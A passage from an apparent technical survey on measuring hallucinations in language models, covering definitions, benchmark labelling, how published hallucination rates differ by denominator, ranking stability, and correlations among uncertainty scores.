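With a quota of 32 claims, a response that makes ten claims, all of them supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.31, so its F1@32 is 0.48. A response that makes 40 claims, 24 of them supported, has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.75, so its F1@32 is 0.67. Agnimo and colleagues counted a response as an error if it scored below 0.5, although they also examined other thresholds. Under that rule, the short response is an error even though all its claims are supported, while the long one passes with 16 unsupported claims. F1@K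 may be a sensible measure of how informative a response is, but an uncertainty score can fail to predict it and still detect hallucinations.

### Judge models

A judge model receives the output it grades, usually with a source or a reference answer, and returns a verdict or a rating. It needs no special training, and researchers can change what it measures by rewriting the instruction. This flexibility is also its main weakness as a measure, because two papers that use the same judge with different instructions may be measuring different constructs. Researchers who use a judge assume that it applies the intended definition and that irrelevant features such as style don't affect its verdicts.

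Some systems combine judges. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark for answers based on documents, uses three models from different companies as judges. This reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks, but not of mistakes that all three make. For example, all three might accept a claim because it is true and overlook that the document never mentions it.

Tamber and colleagues proposed FaithJudge to make a judge agree more closely with human annotators. Before assessing a summary, the judge is given other summaries of the same article, along with the passages that people marked as hallucinations and the labels they chose. FaithBench has ten annotated summaries per article, so the judge can use nine as examples when assessing the tenth. The examples show how people applied the definition to that article, including in borderline cases that a general instruction would leave open. The method therefore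 works only for articles that people have already annotated, and agreement with those annotators is partly built in.

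## Definitions of hallucination and the rates built on them

Researchers test all these metrics against labels, and every label depends on a definition of hallucination. These definitions differ on which statements count. Published "hallucination rates" also differ in the task given to the model and in the denominator. Comparing two rates because they share a name risks the jingle fallacy of assuming they measure the same thing.

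### Three definitions and one true statement

The word "hallucination" was first used in computer vision, where it described something useful, such as the detail a program invents to sharpen a photograph. Researchers studying systems that summarise, translate or otherwise rework a text later used it for errors. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, define a hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In their example, an article says that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary says 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is neither supported nor contradicted by the source, and may well be true.

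This definition requires a source to check the output against, and someone who asks a chatbot a trivia question usually doesn't supply one. Ji and colleagues found no standard definition for question answering, where researchers mostly treated world knowledge as the source. In translation, most researchers reserved "hallucination" for output with no connection to the original text. Ji and colleagues distinguished factuality from faithfulness, but they found papers that used "factuality" to mean agreement with the source, which makes the two terms synonyms.

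Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, widened the definition to suit chatbots. They distinguish factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions, the context the user supplied, or the rest of the model's own response. Under this definition, a model asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish hallucinates if it replies that the capital is Paris.

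Bang, Ji and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2022 survey, object in *HalluLens* (2025) that this mixes two problems. They define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with its input, and they treat factual error as a separate matter. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. That has been false since the Paris Games of 2024, but it is consistent with the training data, so it is not a hallucination. In another example, a document says that the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and a user asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is factually correct but is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

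This definition is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by asking about Wikipedia articles, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and about made-up things, which no model can have learned about. Their definition also excludes any falsehood that some part of the training data supports. Huang and colleagues count it as a hallucination when a model repeats the common error that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb, but Bang and colleagues would not if the model had learned the error from its training data.

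The definitions can classify the same statement differently. Suppose a model summarises the article about the Ebola vaccine and adds that Ebola takes its name from a river in central Africa, which is true but not mentioned in the article. Under the 2022 definition, the addition is an extrinsic hallucination. Under Huang and colleagues' definition, it is a faithfulness hallucination rather than a factuality one, because they count unstated details as departures from the context. (Their example is a model that assumes a nurse is a woman.) For Bang and colleagues, it is an intrinsic hallucination, because they extend "intrinsic" to statements in a summary that do not exist in the source. The table adds three other cases.

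| Statement | Unfaithful to the source (2022) | Factuality or faithfulness (2024) | Training data or input (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True addition to a summary | Extrinsic hallucination | Faithfulness hallucination | Intrinsic hallucination |
| True answer that contradicts the document | Intrinsic hallucination | Faithfulness hallucination | Intrinsic hallucination |
| Summary that repeats an error in its source | No hallucination | Factuality hallucination | No hallucination |
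| Outdated answer that the training data supported | Hallucination only if world knowledge is the source | Factuality hallucination | No hallucination |

The sentence about the river is some kind of hallucination under all three definitions, but many practitioners would accept it. The annotators of FaithBench, the set of summaries described earlier, would have labeled it "benign". Whoever builds a benchmark decides whether benign cases count as errors, and that decision can raise or lower a detector's score.

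"Faithfulness" can also mean consistency within a response. Huang and colleagues count it as a faithfulness failure when a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then writes x = 3. This kind of consistency differs from both source faithfulness and reasoning faithfulness. A check for contradictions would catch the algebra error but miss reasoning whose steps agree with one another but had no influence on the model's answer. Researchers also disagree about what reasoning faithfulness requires.

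Some uses of "hallucination" are wider still. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores ten subtypes, one of which covers failures to follow the task's requirements. In one case, a model wrote its reasoning before the data object the prompt asked for, so the program could not read the answer. The scoring rules counted this as evidence of hallucination, although nothing in the case suggests that the model made anything up.

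### How benchmarks turn a definition into labels

A benchmark settles many details that a definition leaves open. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) reviews benchmarks for hallucination detectors and sorts them by provenance, typology and granularity. It treats a reported score as a property of the detector and the benchmark together. Two scores are comparable only if the benchmarks have similar examples, labels, units and metrics.

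Provenance is how the errors got into the data. For some benchmarks, such as RAGTruth, researchers collect ordinary model outputs and then look for hallucinations. For others, they provoke genuine errors. In PsiloQA, for example, they withhold the passage a model needs to answer the question. For synthetic benchmarks, they make the errors themselves, for instance by altering correct text. A detector trained or tested on synthetic errors may learn to recognise the method of alteration. Belikova and Rykov infer this from how the data were made, and did not run detectors across the three kinds of benchmark.

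A benchmark's typology is the set of distinctions its labels make. A benchmark with only two labels, such as FActScore's "supported" and "unsupported", puts a contradiction, an unsupported addition and an invalid inference in the same class. RAGTruth separates conflicts with the source from baseless additions, and obvious cases of each from subtle ones. Belikova and Rykov found rough but not exact equivalents across these schemes. A detector that finds contradictions but misses additions could do well on one benchmark and badly on another without any change in its ability.

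Granularity is the unit that people label and detectors predict. It may be a whole response, a single claim or a span (a marked stretch of text). In one illustration, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks characters, words, entities or sentences, and on the metric used with each.

The choice of metric matters even when the unit stays the same. Suppose that a model writes "The museum opened in March 1934" and that the year is wrong. One annotator marks "1934", which is four characters long, and another marks "opened in March 1934", which is twenty. If a detector marks only "1934" and the second annotator's span is the reference, the result depends on the rule:

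- exact matching gives 0, because the boundaries differ;
- intersection over union, the characters in both spans divided by the characters in either, gives 4/20, or 0.20;
- Span Coverage F1, which Belikova and Rykov propose, gives 1, because the predicted span lies inside the reference.

If the detector marks the longer span and the reference is "1934", Span Coverage F1 drops to 0, while intersection over union is still 0.20.

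Belikova and Rykov studied disagreement over hallucination spans on Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark that keeps each annotator's markings. They used 154 English examples with 1,665 sets of spans. Among pairs of annotators who had both marked something but disagreed, 22.3% differed only in how far the same spans extended. They then treated each annotator as a detector and scored that person's spans against the other annotators' spans. When the reference was the text marked by most of the others, the average score was 0.288 for exact matching and 0.410 for Span Coverage F1. When the same annotations were scored against all the text marked by any of the others, exact matching fell to 0.071 and Span Coverage F1 rose to 0.750.

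They show that their own metric gives a perfect score to a detector that marks just one character inside every reference span, covering only 3.1% of the text in those spans. They therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 alongside a measure of overlap.

### A physician who scored worse than GPT-3.5

A score can also fail because it doesn't measure the property in its definition. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) defines a hallucination as a statement, made without qualifying language, that a competent expert judges incoherent, false or unverified. The researchers collected 64 questions about voting procedures and medical complaints. A political consultant helped write the voting questions and their answers. The researchers wrote the medical questions from public resources, and a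 physician answered them. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the same 64 questions, and a program gave every response twelve scores.

The physician did considerably worse than GPT-3.5 on the total hallucination score, and the published figures suggest why. For the political questions, the total equals the score for factual claims minus the score for references that ground them. Whether the claims are true does not affect this calculation. The expert's total is 10.71 − 1.54, or about 9.2, and GPT-3.5's is 11.60 − 0.57, or about 11.0. For the medical questions, the same subtraction gives about 14.9 for the physician and about 3.2 for GPT-3.5. The physician's answers were dense with claims and cited nothing, so no references offset them.

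When Norman and colleagues asked the physician about the missing citations, he explained that doctors do not cite sources to their patients. When they pressed him to name one, he said "med school". He also scored higher for speculative language, because doctors often list several possible diagnoses before ordering tests. The paper's own definition exempts suitably qualified statements, so this habit should count in his favour.

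Other scores in the set were uninformative. Four of the twelve were zero for both the experts and the model in both fields, because they measure features such as disclaimers that a text is fictional. Three more measure how closely the wording matches the reference answers. The experts wrote those answers, so their near-perfect results come from comparing a text with itself.

Norman and colleagues conclude that experts have to take part from the beginning. But their experts supplied the reference answers, so the study does not cleanly compare labels made with and without experts. It provides better evidence about the scores. If a metric rates a physician's answers as more hallucinated than an old chatbot's because the physician cites no sources, it is measuring writing style. One physician and one model are enough to show that this can happen, but not how often.

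### What a hallucination rate divides by

Published hallucination rates also depend on how failed summaries are counted. The rate on Vectara's leaderboard is the share of a model's article summaries that HHEM flags. Tamber and colleagues report that this leaderboard tracks refusals separately, by counting responses of five words or fewer. A second leaderboard from the same group, which uses FaithJudge, counts a failure to summarise the article as a hallucination. A model that often fails to produce a summary could therefore have a low rate on the first leaderboard and a high rate on the second. A model that copied out the article would avoid hallucinations on both.

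AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, also reports a "hallucination rate", but its factual questions come without a document. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including abstentions. It measures how often a model that did not answer correctly gave a wrong answer when it could have abstained, so this section calls it the guess rate.

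Let c be the share of correct answers, w the share of wrong answers and a the share of abstentions, so that c + w + a = 1. Three rates are then possible:

error share = w

error rate among attempts = w / (c + w)

guess rate = w / (w + a)

Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and 15% wrongly, and abstains on 5%. Model B answers 30% correctly and 20% wrongly, and abstains on 50%. The guess rate, which is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, is 75% for A (15/20) and 29% for B (20/70). The error share, or wrong answers as a share of all questions, is 15% for A and 20% for B. Among attempted questions, A is wrong on 16% (15/95) and B on 40% (20/50). B therefore looks far better than A on the guess rate but worse on the other two measures.

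All of these rates are legitimate, but they measure different things. The error share is how often someone who asks many questions will receive a false answer. The error rate among attempts is the chance that a given answer is false. The guess rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it lacks the right one, and it can alarm a reader who mistakes it for either of the others. For example, a model that got 99 questions right and one wrong, and never abstained, would have a guess rate of 100%.

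Real models also rank differently depending on which rate is used. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on new questions generated from Wikipedia. It reports a "non-hallucination rate", which counts both correct answers and abstentions as acceptable and so equals one minus the error share. It also reports how often each model abstained, so all three rates can be calculated.

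| Model | Error share | Error rate among attempts | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.1% | 7.3% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 99% |
| Claude-4.5 | 8.2% | 8.8% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 9.0% | 9.0% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15.0% | 16.7% | 60% |

Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, gave more than twice as many wrong answers as GPT-5, yet its guess rate is lower because it abstained on 10% of the questions. Gemini 3 and GPT-5 have almost the same error share but very different guess rates. Across the panel, models abstained on only 2.3% of questions on average, so the error share and the error rate among attempts ranked the models almost identically. The guess rate produces a different ranking because its denominator contains only wrong answers and abstentions, so even a few abstentions change it substantially.

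Whether abstention deserves credit depends on the question. HalluLens includes a test with questions that a model should be able to answer from its training data, where an ideal model never declines, and another with questions about things that do not exist, where it should always decline. A single rate over both kinds of question would depend on the proportion of each.

Rates for longer texts also depend on what counts as one claim. If a biography contains two false statements, its hallucination rate is 20% when a program divides it into ten claims, but 10% when a more thorough program finds twenty claims, two of them false. A benchmark that labels whole responses would mark the biography as hallucinated, giving a rate of 100% for that one response.

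### How stable the rankings are

Readers often care more about which model is best than about the exact rate. If hallucination were one stable property of a model, different tests should rank models in much the same order. Deniz and colleagues compared the ranking from their new questions with that of an existing leaderboard, whose hallucination score draws on three older question sets. The two rankings agreed on which model was better in 77.9% of 190 pairs. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on such pairs, was 0.57. Both rankings had the same top four models in the same order.

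Some of the disagreement is noise. Deniz and colleagues generated their test three times, and the stability score they report implies that the resulting rankings correlated at about 0.74. The rankings varied partly because many models had similar scores. Of the 14 models in the main comparison, 13 had non-hallucination rates between 85.6% and 92.9%, so a one-point difference could move a model several places.

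Some of the disagreement between the new ranking and older tests may reflect what the older tests measure. The new ranking correlated at 0.70 with SimpleQA and at 0.65 with TriviaQA, which both test factual recall. Its correlation with TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, was only 0.29 and not statistically significant. A model can answer many obscure questions correctly and still repeat a myth, and an average over the three tests hides this difference. The same study found a more extreme case in safety tests. An average of nine tests had almost no correlation with the new safety ranking (−0.02), but the seven that measured refusal of harmful requests correlated with it at 0.67.

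Rankings of source faithfulness also depend on the detector. Tamber and colleagues ranked ten models by the number of summaries in which people had marked a hallucination of any kind, then counted the pairs of models that other rankings put in the opposite order. FaithJudge's ranking reversed six of the 45 pairs, and the HHEM leaderboard reversed 16. A random order would reverse 22.5 on average, so the HHEM leaderboard was closer to a random order than to the human ranking.

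That comparison favours FaithJudge. The articles in FaithBench were chosen because detectors, including HHEM, disagreed on them, so they are unusually hard for HHEM. FaithJudge also had annotated summaries of the same articles to learn from. The human ranking changed depending on whether Tamber and colleagues counted unwanted, benign or questionable hallucinations. FaithJudge flagged 81% of the summaries with an unwanted hallucination but only 40% of those with a benign one, which suggests that it partly judges whether an addition is true, although its task is to judge whether the article supports it.

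A ranking also depends on the choice of prompts. Tang and colleagues gave 79 models the same 80 prompts, including requests for stories that stay within a sheet of facts, and scored each response for imagination and hallucination. Among the 58 models with a usable response to every prompt, the prompts accounted for 74.5% of the variance in imagination scores for individual responses, and the models accounted for 0.41%.

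Averaging over many prompts makes the models easier to tell apart. The standard formulas for the reliability of an average over n prompts are:

relative reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_rest / n)

absolute reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_prompt / n + V_rest / n)

V_model and V_prompt are the variances due to models and prompts, and V_rest is the remaining variance. Relative reliability applies when every model answers the same prompts and only their ranking matters. Absolute reliability applies to the scores themselves, which also depend on how hard the prompts are. For imagination, with n = 80, relative reliability is 0.41 / (0.41 + 0.31), or 0.57, and absolute reliability is 0.25.

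Tang and colleagues report better figures for hallucination, 0.77 and 0.66. By the formulas, these imply that models account for about 2% of the variance in single hallucination scores and prompts for about 39%, so the score of one response depends far more on the prompt than on the model. A hallucination ranking is fairly reliable when all the models answer the same 80 prompts, but if they answered different prompts, the comparison would partly reflect differences between the prompts. The scores have some external support, since they correlated at 0.69 with the average rating of two human annotators across individual responses.

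### Whether the rates measure general capability

Stronger models tend to know more, so they make fewer factual errors. A hallucination rate might therefore be little more than another measure of capability. This is a question of discriminant validity, and the formulas above give part of the answer. The error share can be written as a product:

error share = (1 − c) × guess rate

For model A, that is 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15. The factor 1 − c, the share of questions a model fails to answer correctly, measures ability. A model can thus reduce its error share by learning more facts, without becoming more cautious on questions it still can't answer correctly.

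*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* proposes a way to separate model size from more specific abilities. Factor analysis, the usual method in psychology, explains many test scores by a few hidden abilities. When applied to language models, it tends to produce one dominant factor that appears to represent size. Scaling laws, from computer science, use size to predict performance, but the versions that extract abilities from benchmark scores ignore measurement error and overfit the observed benchmarks. The thesis combines both approaches in a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, with some error. When fitted to results from a public leaderboard, this model removed the dominant factor and did better than factor analysis on measures that favor simple explanations. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks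 better than the scaling laws did.

The scores came from difficult reasoning and language tasks, so the thesis offers no direct evidence about hallucination, but it does give a reason to be careful with convergent evidence. Two hallucination rates may correlate across models only because large models do better on both, and the correlation could disappear among models of equal ability. Tang and colleagues found something similar for imagination and hallucination, whose correlation across models shrank from −0.41 to −0.09 when they controlled for capability. Their capability measure was partly based on imagination scores, so controlling for it may have removed too much of the correlation.

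Deniz and colleagues' figures allow a more direct check because they include models of different sizes from the same family. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the error share falls steeply as the models get larger, while the guess rate calculated from the same responses hardly changes.

| Gemma 3 model, by number of parameters | Error share | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 53.6% | 98% |
| 4 billion | 25.8% | 98% |
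| 12 billion | 17.3% | 96% |
| 27 billion | 14.4% | 95% |

The larger models knew more of the answers, but when they didn't know, they were almost as likely as the smallest to give a wrong answer. Three models from the Qwen3.5 family showed a similar pattern. Between 4 billion and 122 billion parameters, the error share fell from 15% to 9%, while the guess rate rose from 60% to 70% and then fell to 66%. On this test, the error share mostly reflects how much a model knows, and the guess rate reflects something that size does little to change. Seven models on one set of questions are weak evidence. A stronger test would add guess rates to a statistical model like the one in the thesis and check whether they form a separate factor.

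Even if the guess rate is separate from capability, it may not measure whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. Suppose a model answers every question and gets 80% right, so its guess rate is 100%. Its developers then make it decline half of all questions at random. It now gets 40% of all questions right and 10% wrong, and its guess rate drops to 10/60, or 17%, although it is no better at telling what it knows from what it doesn't. The error rate among attempted questions stays at 20%.

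## Correlations among uncertainty and faithfulness metrics

Hallucination rates that share a name can differ because their definitions or denominators differ. Metrics that flag individual answers can also differ despite sharing a name, and metrics with different names and formulas may rank answers in nearly the same order. Researchers can look for both problems by computing several metrics on the same answers and correlating the scores. So far, metrics computed from the same inputs, such as one set of token probabilities, have often been near duplicates, while those computed from different inputs often agree poorly, even when they share a name.

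### Convergence and redundancy

Suppose two scores correlate at 0.85. If both are meant to measure a model's uncertainty and they work in different ways, the correlation is evidence of convergent validity. If one is meant to measure uncertainty and the other source faithfulness, the same correlation suggests that at least one of them doesn't measure what its name implies. If the second score is a new and slower way to measure uncertainty, the correlation raises the question of whether it is needed.

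Psychologists have argued over whether grit, which its proponents define as perseverance and passion for long-term goals, is distinct from conscientiousness, a much older personality trait. *Much Ado About Grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2017) pooled 88 samples with almost 67,000 people and found that the two correlated at 0.84 after correction for unreliability. This counted against the proponents' claim that grit was something new. But the traits were not fully interchangeable, because one component of grit, perseverance of effort, still predicted academic performance after the researchers controlled for conscientiousness.

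A high correlation leaves more room for such differences than one might expect. If metrics A and B correlate at r(A,B), and A correlates with some outside variable Z at r(A,Z), then the correlation between B and Z must lie in this range:

r(A,B) × r(A,Z) ± √[(1 − r(A,B)²) × (1 − r(A,Z)²)]

If metrics A and B correlate at 0.78, and A correlates with errors at 0.50, B's correlation with errors could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.93. Even if A and B correlate at 0.95, the range is 0.20 to 0.75. Evidence that one metric detects hallucinations therefore doesn't necessarily apply to another metric that correlates with it.

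To tell convergence from redundancy, researchers need to know whether the metrics share a method, because a shared method can produce a correlation on its own. They also need to know whether each metric has incremental validity, meaning that it predicts something beyond what the other predicts, as perseverance of effort did.

### Forty-six uncertainty scores on four tasks

Agnimo and colleagues computed their 46 uncertainty scores for three models on four tasks. One task, RAGTruth, has human labels for source faithfulness. The other three came from HalluLens, and a judge model supplied their labels. PreciseWikiQA consists of short factual questions, LongWiki requires long answers, and NonExistentRefusal contains questions about things that do not exist.

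RAGTruth includes the text of each response but not the token probabilities. The human labels would not have applied to new responses, so the researchers fed each original response back through the model that generated it and recorded the probability of every token. Scores based on token probabilities are therefore computed from the response that people labelled, while scores based on repeated sampling, such as semantic entropy, are computed from ten new responses to the same prompt.

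The researchers then ranked the scores by performance for each combination of task and model, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When the model stayed the same and the task changed, the average tau was between 0.09 and 0.13. A score that beat another on one task therefore had only about a 55% chance of beating it on a different task. Rankings were more consistent when the task stayed the same and the model changed. Tau was then 0.71 on LongWiki, 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA, 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 on NonExistentRefusal, which means that between 65% and 86% of pairs were in the same order.

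The table gives the AUROC of seven scores on each task, averaged over the three models, with response length in tokens as a baseline. LUQ is a sampling score that equals one minus the average degree to which sampled answers entail one another. Claim-conditioned probability and AttentionScore are explained below.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
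| Sequence score | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| LUQ | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

LUQ was among the best scores on PreciseWikiQA and LongWiki but did worse than chance on RAGTruth. The contrast was sharpest for the Mistral model, where the sequence score reached 0.76 and LUQ only 0.31 on the same 1,959 responses. When one response contained a hallucination and another did not, LUQ rated the hallucinated one as less uncertain 69% of the time. A paper could call either score "uncertainty", but the two would lead to opposite conclusions about which responses to check. One possible reason is that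 RAGTruth mixes summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data. If the type of task with the most errors also produces the most uniform samples, a score based on sampling will rate hallucinated responses as less uncertain.

Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a response's hidden state is, also ranked responses in the wrong direction. Its AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.27, meaning that responses with more familiar hidden states were more likely to contain hallucinations. Reversing the sign would raise the AUROC to 0.73, higher than the average for any of the uncertainty scores, so the distance does carry information about hallucinations. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucination need not be unusual for the model that produced it. But a score that has to be reversed before it detects errors is hard to defend as a measure of uncertainty.

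Most scores did poorly on RAGTruth. Only four of the 46 averaged above 0.60, and the best of them, AttentionScore, did no better than counting tokens. AlignScore, which compares a response with a reference text, reached 0.71. The type of error doesn't seem to explain the weak results, because the scores ranked similarly for contradictions of the source and for baseless additions. A simpler explanation is that a model can give high probabilities to a well-known fact that the source does not mention. If so, the scores may still measure uncertainty, but the RAGTruth results show that uncertainty is a poor guide to source faithfulness.

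The results also varied by model. The sequence score was 0.76 for Mistral but 0.53 for Llama 2 7B. P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, reached 0.63 for Llama 2 13B but was below 0.5 for the other two models.

All three models date from 2023 and have only 7 to 13 billion parameters. Agnimo and colleagues had little choice, because RAGTruth labels a fixed set of responses, and these were the small open-weight models among those that generated them. The models made so many errors that some results rest on few acceptable answers. Llama 2 7B failed to abstain on 1,928 of 2,000 questions about nonexistent things, leaving only 72 acceptable responses. On PreciseWikiQA, it got 1,637 of 1,767 answers wrong. A current model would make fewer errors and probably different ones, so the AUROCs in the table are a poor guide to how well these scores would work today. The finding that a score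 can work on one task and fail on another is less likely to depend on the age of the models, but confirming this would require repeating the study with newer ones.

### Near duplicates

A different question is whether two scores put the same responses in the same order. Agnimo and colleagues calculated rank correlations among the seven measures with the highest average AUROC, one of which was the token count. Three of them formed a tight group in which every correlation was at least 0.78:

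- the sequence score, which needs only the probabilities of the tokens in the response;
- claim-conditioned probability, which looks at up to ten alternatives for each token and uses an entailment model to judge whether they would change the meaning of the claim;
- CocoaMSP, which multiplies the sequence score by the average dissimilarity between the response and ten sampled responses.

The three metrics require very different amounts of computation. The sequence score takes almost none beyond generating the response, claim-conditioned probability needs a second model, and CocoaMSP needs ten more responses and a model to compare them. All three use the same token probabilities, so their agreement does not come from independent methods, although Agnimo and colleagues find the correlations informative because the metrics are constructed differently.

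Some of CocoaMSP's correlation with the sequence score is built in, because CocoaMSP is the product of that score and a dissimilarity term. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so if the two logarithms were uncorrelated and varied equally, their sum would still correlate at 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each. If the sequence score varied more than the dissimilarity, its built-in correlation with CocoaMSP would be higher. A correlation of about 0.78 between CocoaMSP and the sequence score would therefore be weak evidence that disagreement among samples and low token probabilities reflect the same underlying uncertainty. Testing that would require correlating the two factors with each other.

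The scores in this group are not exact duplicates either. Claim-conditioned probability beat the sequence score by 0.06 on both LongWiki and NonExistentRefusal, while CocoaMSP fell 0.07 below the sequence score on the latter.

HUQ-MD may be closer to a true duplicate of perplexity. It merges each response's perplexity rank with its Mahalanobis distance rank, yet its average AUROC matched perplexity's to two decimal places on all four tasks. Two scores can have equal AUROCs and still miss different errors, but because HUQ-MD includes perplexity, the match on all four tasks suggests that adding Mahalanobis distance had almost no effect.

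Similar AUROCs don't show that two metrics measure the same thing. AttentionScore uses attention weights, which determine how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. Its AUROC was within 0.02 of the token count's on every task, yet the two correlated at only 0.61. AttentionScore may rise with length because it adds up contributions from individual tokens. Agnimo and colleagues caution that the correlation alone doesn't establish that length is why AttentionScore detects errors.

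The seventh measure, a version of Eccentricity, correlated only weakly with the others. It measures how far sampled answers contradict one another and uses no token probabilities. As in Campbell and Fiske's data, measures that shared a method agreed more closely. However, the correlations cover only the top-performing measures and are averaged over all 12 combinations of task and model, so they would not show whether two measures agreed closely on one task and hardly at all on another.

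### Families of sampling scores

Sampling scores also duplicate one another. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 uncertainty scores for language models that grade students' work. It tested 14 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 14 questions in subjects such as chemistry and essay writing. Each model graded every answer five times, and a grade counted as an error if it differed from the reference grade, which for many of the questions came from two expert graders.

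Four of the scores used only the grades: the number of distinct grades, the share of grades outside the most common one, the entropy of the grades, and a score based on the gap between the two most common grades. For nine others, Li and colleagues measured the similarity of the written explanations for the grades by shared words, by embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) and by entailment, then summarised each set of similarities with three formulas. The last score was discrete semantic entropy, which groups the explanations by entailment.

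The four grade-based scores correlated strongly with one another, as did scores that used the same similarity measure, even when their formulas differed. These patterns held across models, questions and prompts. The scores therefore depended more on the grades or similarity measure they were computed from than on the formula used.

Strong correlations among the four grade-based scores are almost inevitable because all four depend only on how the gradings split. With four possible grades, five gradings can split in only six ways: 5, 4–1, 3–2, 3–1–1, 2–2–1 and 2–1–1–1. Every score is lowest for a unanimous grade and second-lowest, sometimes in a tie, for either 4–1 or 3–2, so the scores can disagree only about the more divided cases. If a paper reported that all four scores detected grading errors, those results would amount to a single piece of evidence.

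How well the scores worked also depended on what they were computed from, so the word "entropy" alone doesn't identify a metric. Li and colleagues ranked 14 scores by AUROC in each setting, with 1 as the best, and averaged the ranks. Entropy over the grades had the best average, 4.71, and discrete semantic entropy had the worst, 9.95. Both apply the entropy formula to the same five outputs, but the first counts grades and the second counts groups of explanations. Two explanations can differ in meaning and still justify the same grade, so semantic entropy may have been measuring variety that didn't matter for the task.

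The ranking varied most from question to question, which agrees with the finding that rankings of uncertainty scores carry over poorly between tasks. In case studies of two public datasets, the grade-based scores did better for the least accurate grader, a small model called StableLM 2, while scores based on the explanations did better for the most accurate, Gemini 3 Flash. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to Gemini's more coherent explanations.

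### Claims that metrics capture different things

Two studies from 2025 seem to support the opposite conclusion. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) concluded that each metric they tested "captures a different facet of model confidence". They tested stated confidence, the sequence score, agreement among samples, and CoCoA, which is the same combination of sequence score and dissimilarity as CocoaMSP, on a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They based this conclusion on AUROC and calibration and did not correlate the metrics with one another.

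| Task | Stated confidence | Sequence score | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| SQuAD (answers in a passage) | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

These AUROCs are evidence that stated confidence differs from the sequence score and CoCoA. On GSM8K, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, although only 65% of its answers were right. Scores almost always near 100% can do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The evidence that the sequence score and CoCoA differ from each other is much weaker, because their AUROCs are almost equal on three of the four tasks.

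CoCoA was better calibrated than the sequence score on SQuAD, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.06, compared with 0.12. But neither raw score is a probability, so Hobelsberger and colleagues converted both to a scale from 0 to 1, using the lowest value and the 98th percentile in each dataset. A different conversion could change the calibration without changing how either score ranks the answers. A gap in calibration is therefore not good evidence that two scores measure different aspects of confidence.

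The study also contains a metric that changes its meaning while keeping its name. In one version of stated confidence, the model answers each question five times and states its confidence each time. The score is the confidence attached to the most common answer, added up and divided by the total confidence:

score = sum of confidence for the most common answer / sum of all confidence

If the model always reports the same confidence, the confidence values cancel out, leaving only the share of samples that gave the most common answer. On GSM8K, where the single-answer version averaged 98.8%, the confidence values can hardly have varied. The five-answer version raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.74–0.78, depending on how the samples were drawn, but it largely measured agreement among samples.

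Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025), in *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, took a more direct approach to what metrics capture. They compared eight uncertainty metrics with estimates of four sources of uncertainty. To get the estimates, they had a model paraphrase a question, clarify the paraphrase, answer it, and then check and possibly revise the answer. They repeated this chain several times and measured what changed at each step:

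- surface-form uncertainty is the average difference in wording between the question and its paraphrases;
- aleatoric uncertainty is the average difference in meaning between the paraphrases and their clarified versions;
- epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the answers after checking;
- operational uncertainty is the difference between the distributions of answers before and after checking.

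They related these estimates to the metrics through mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(U; M) = Σ P(u, m) × log [P(u, m) / (P(u) × P(m))]

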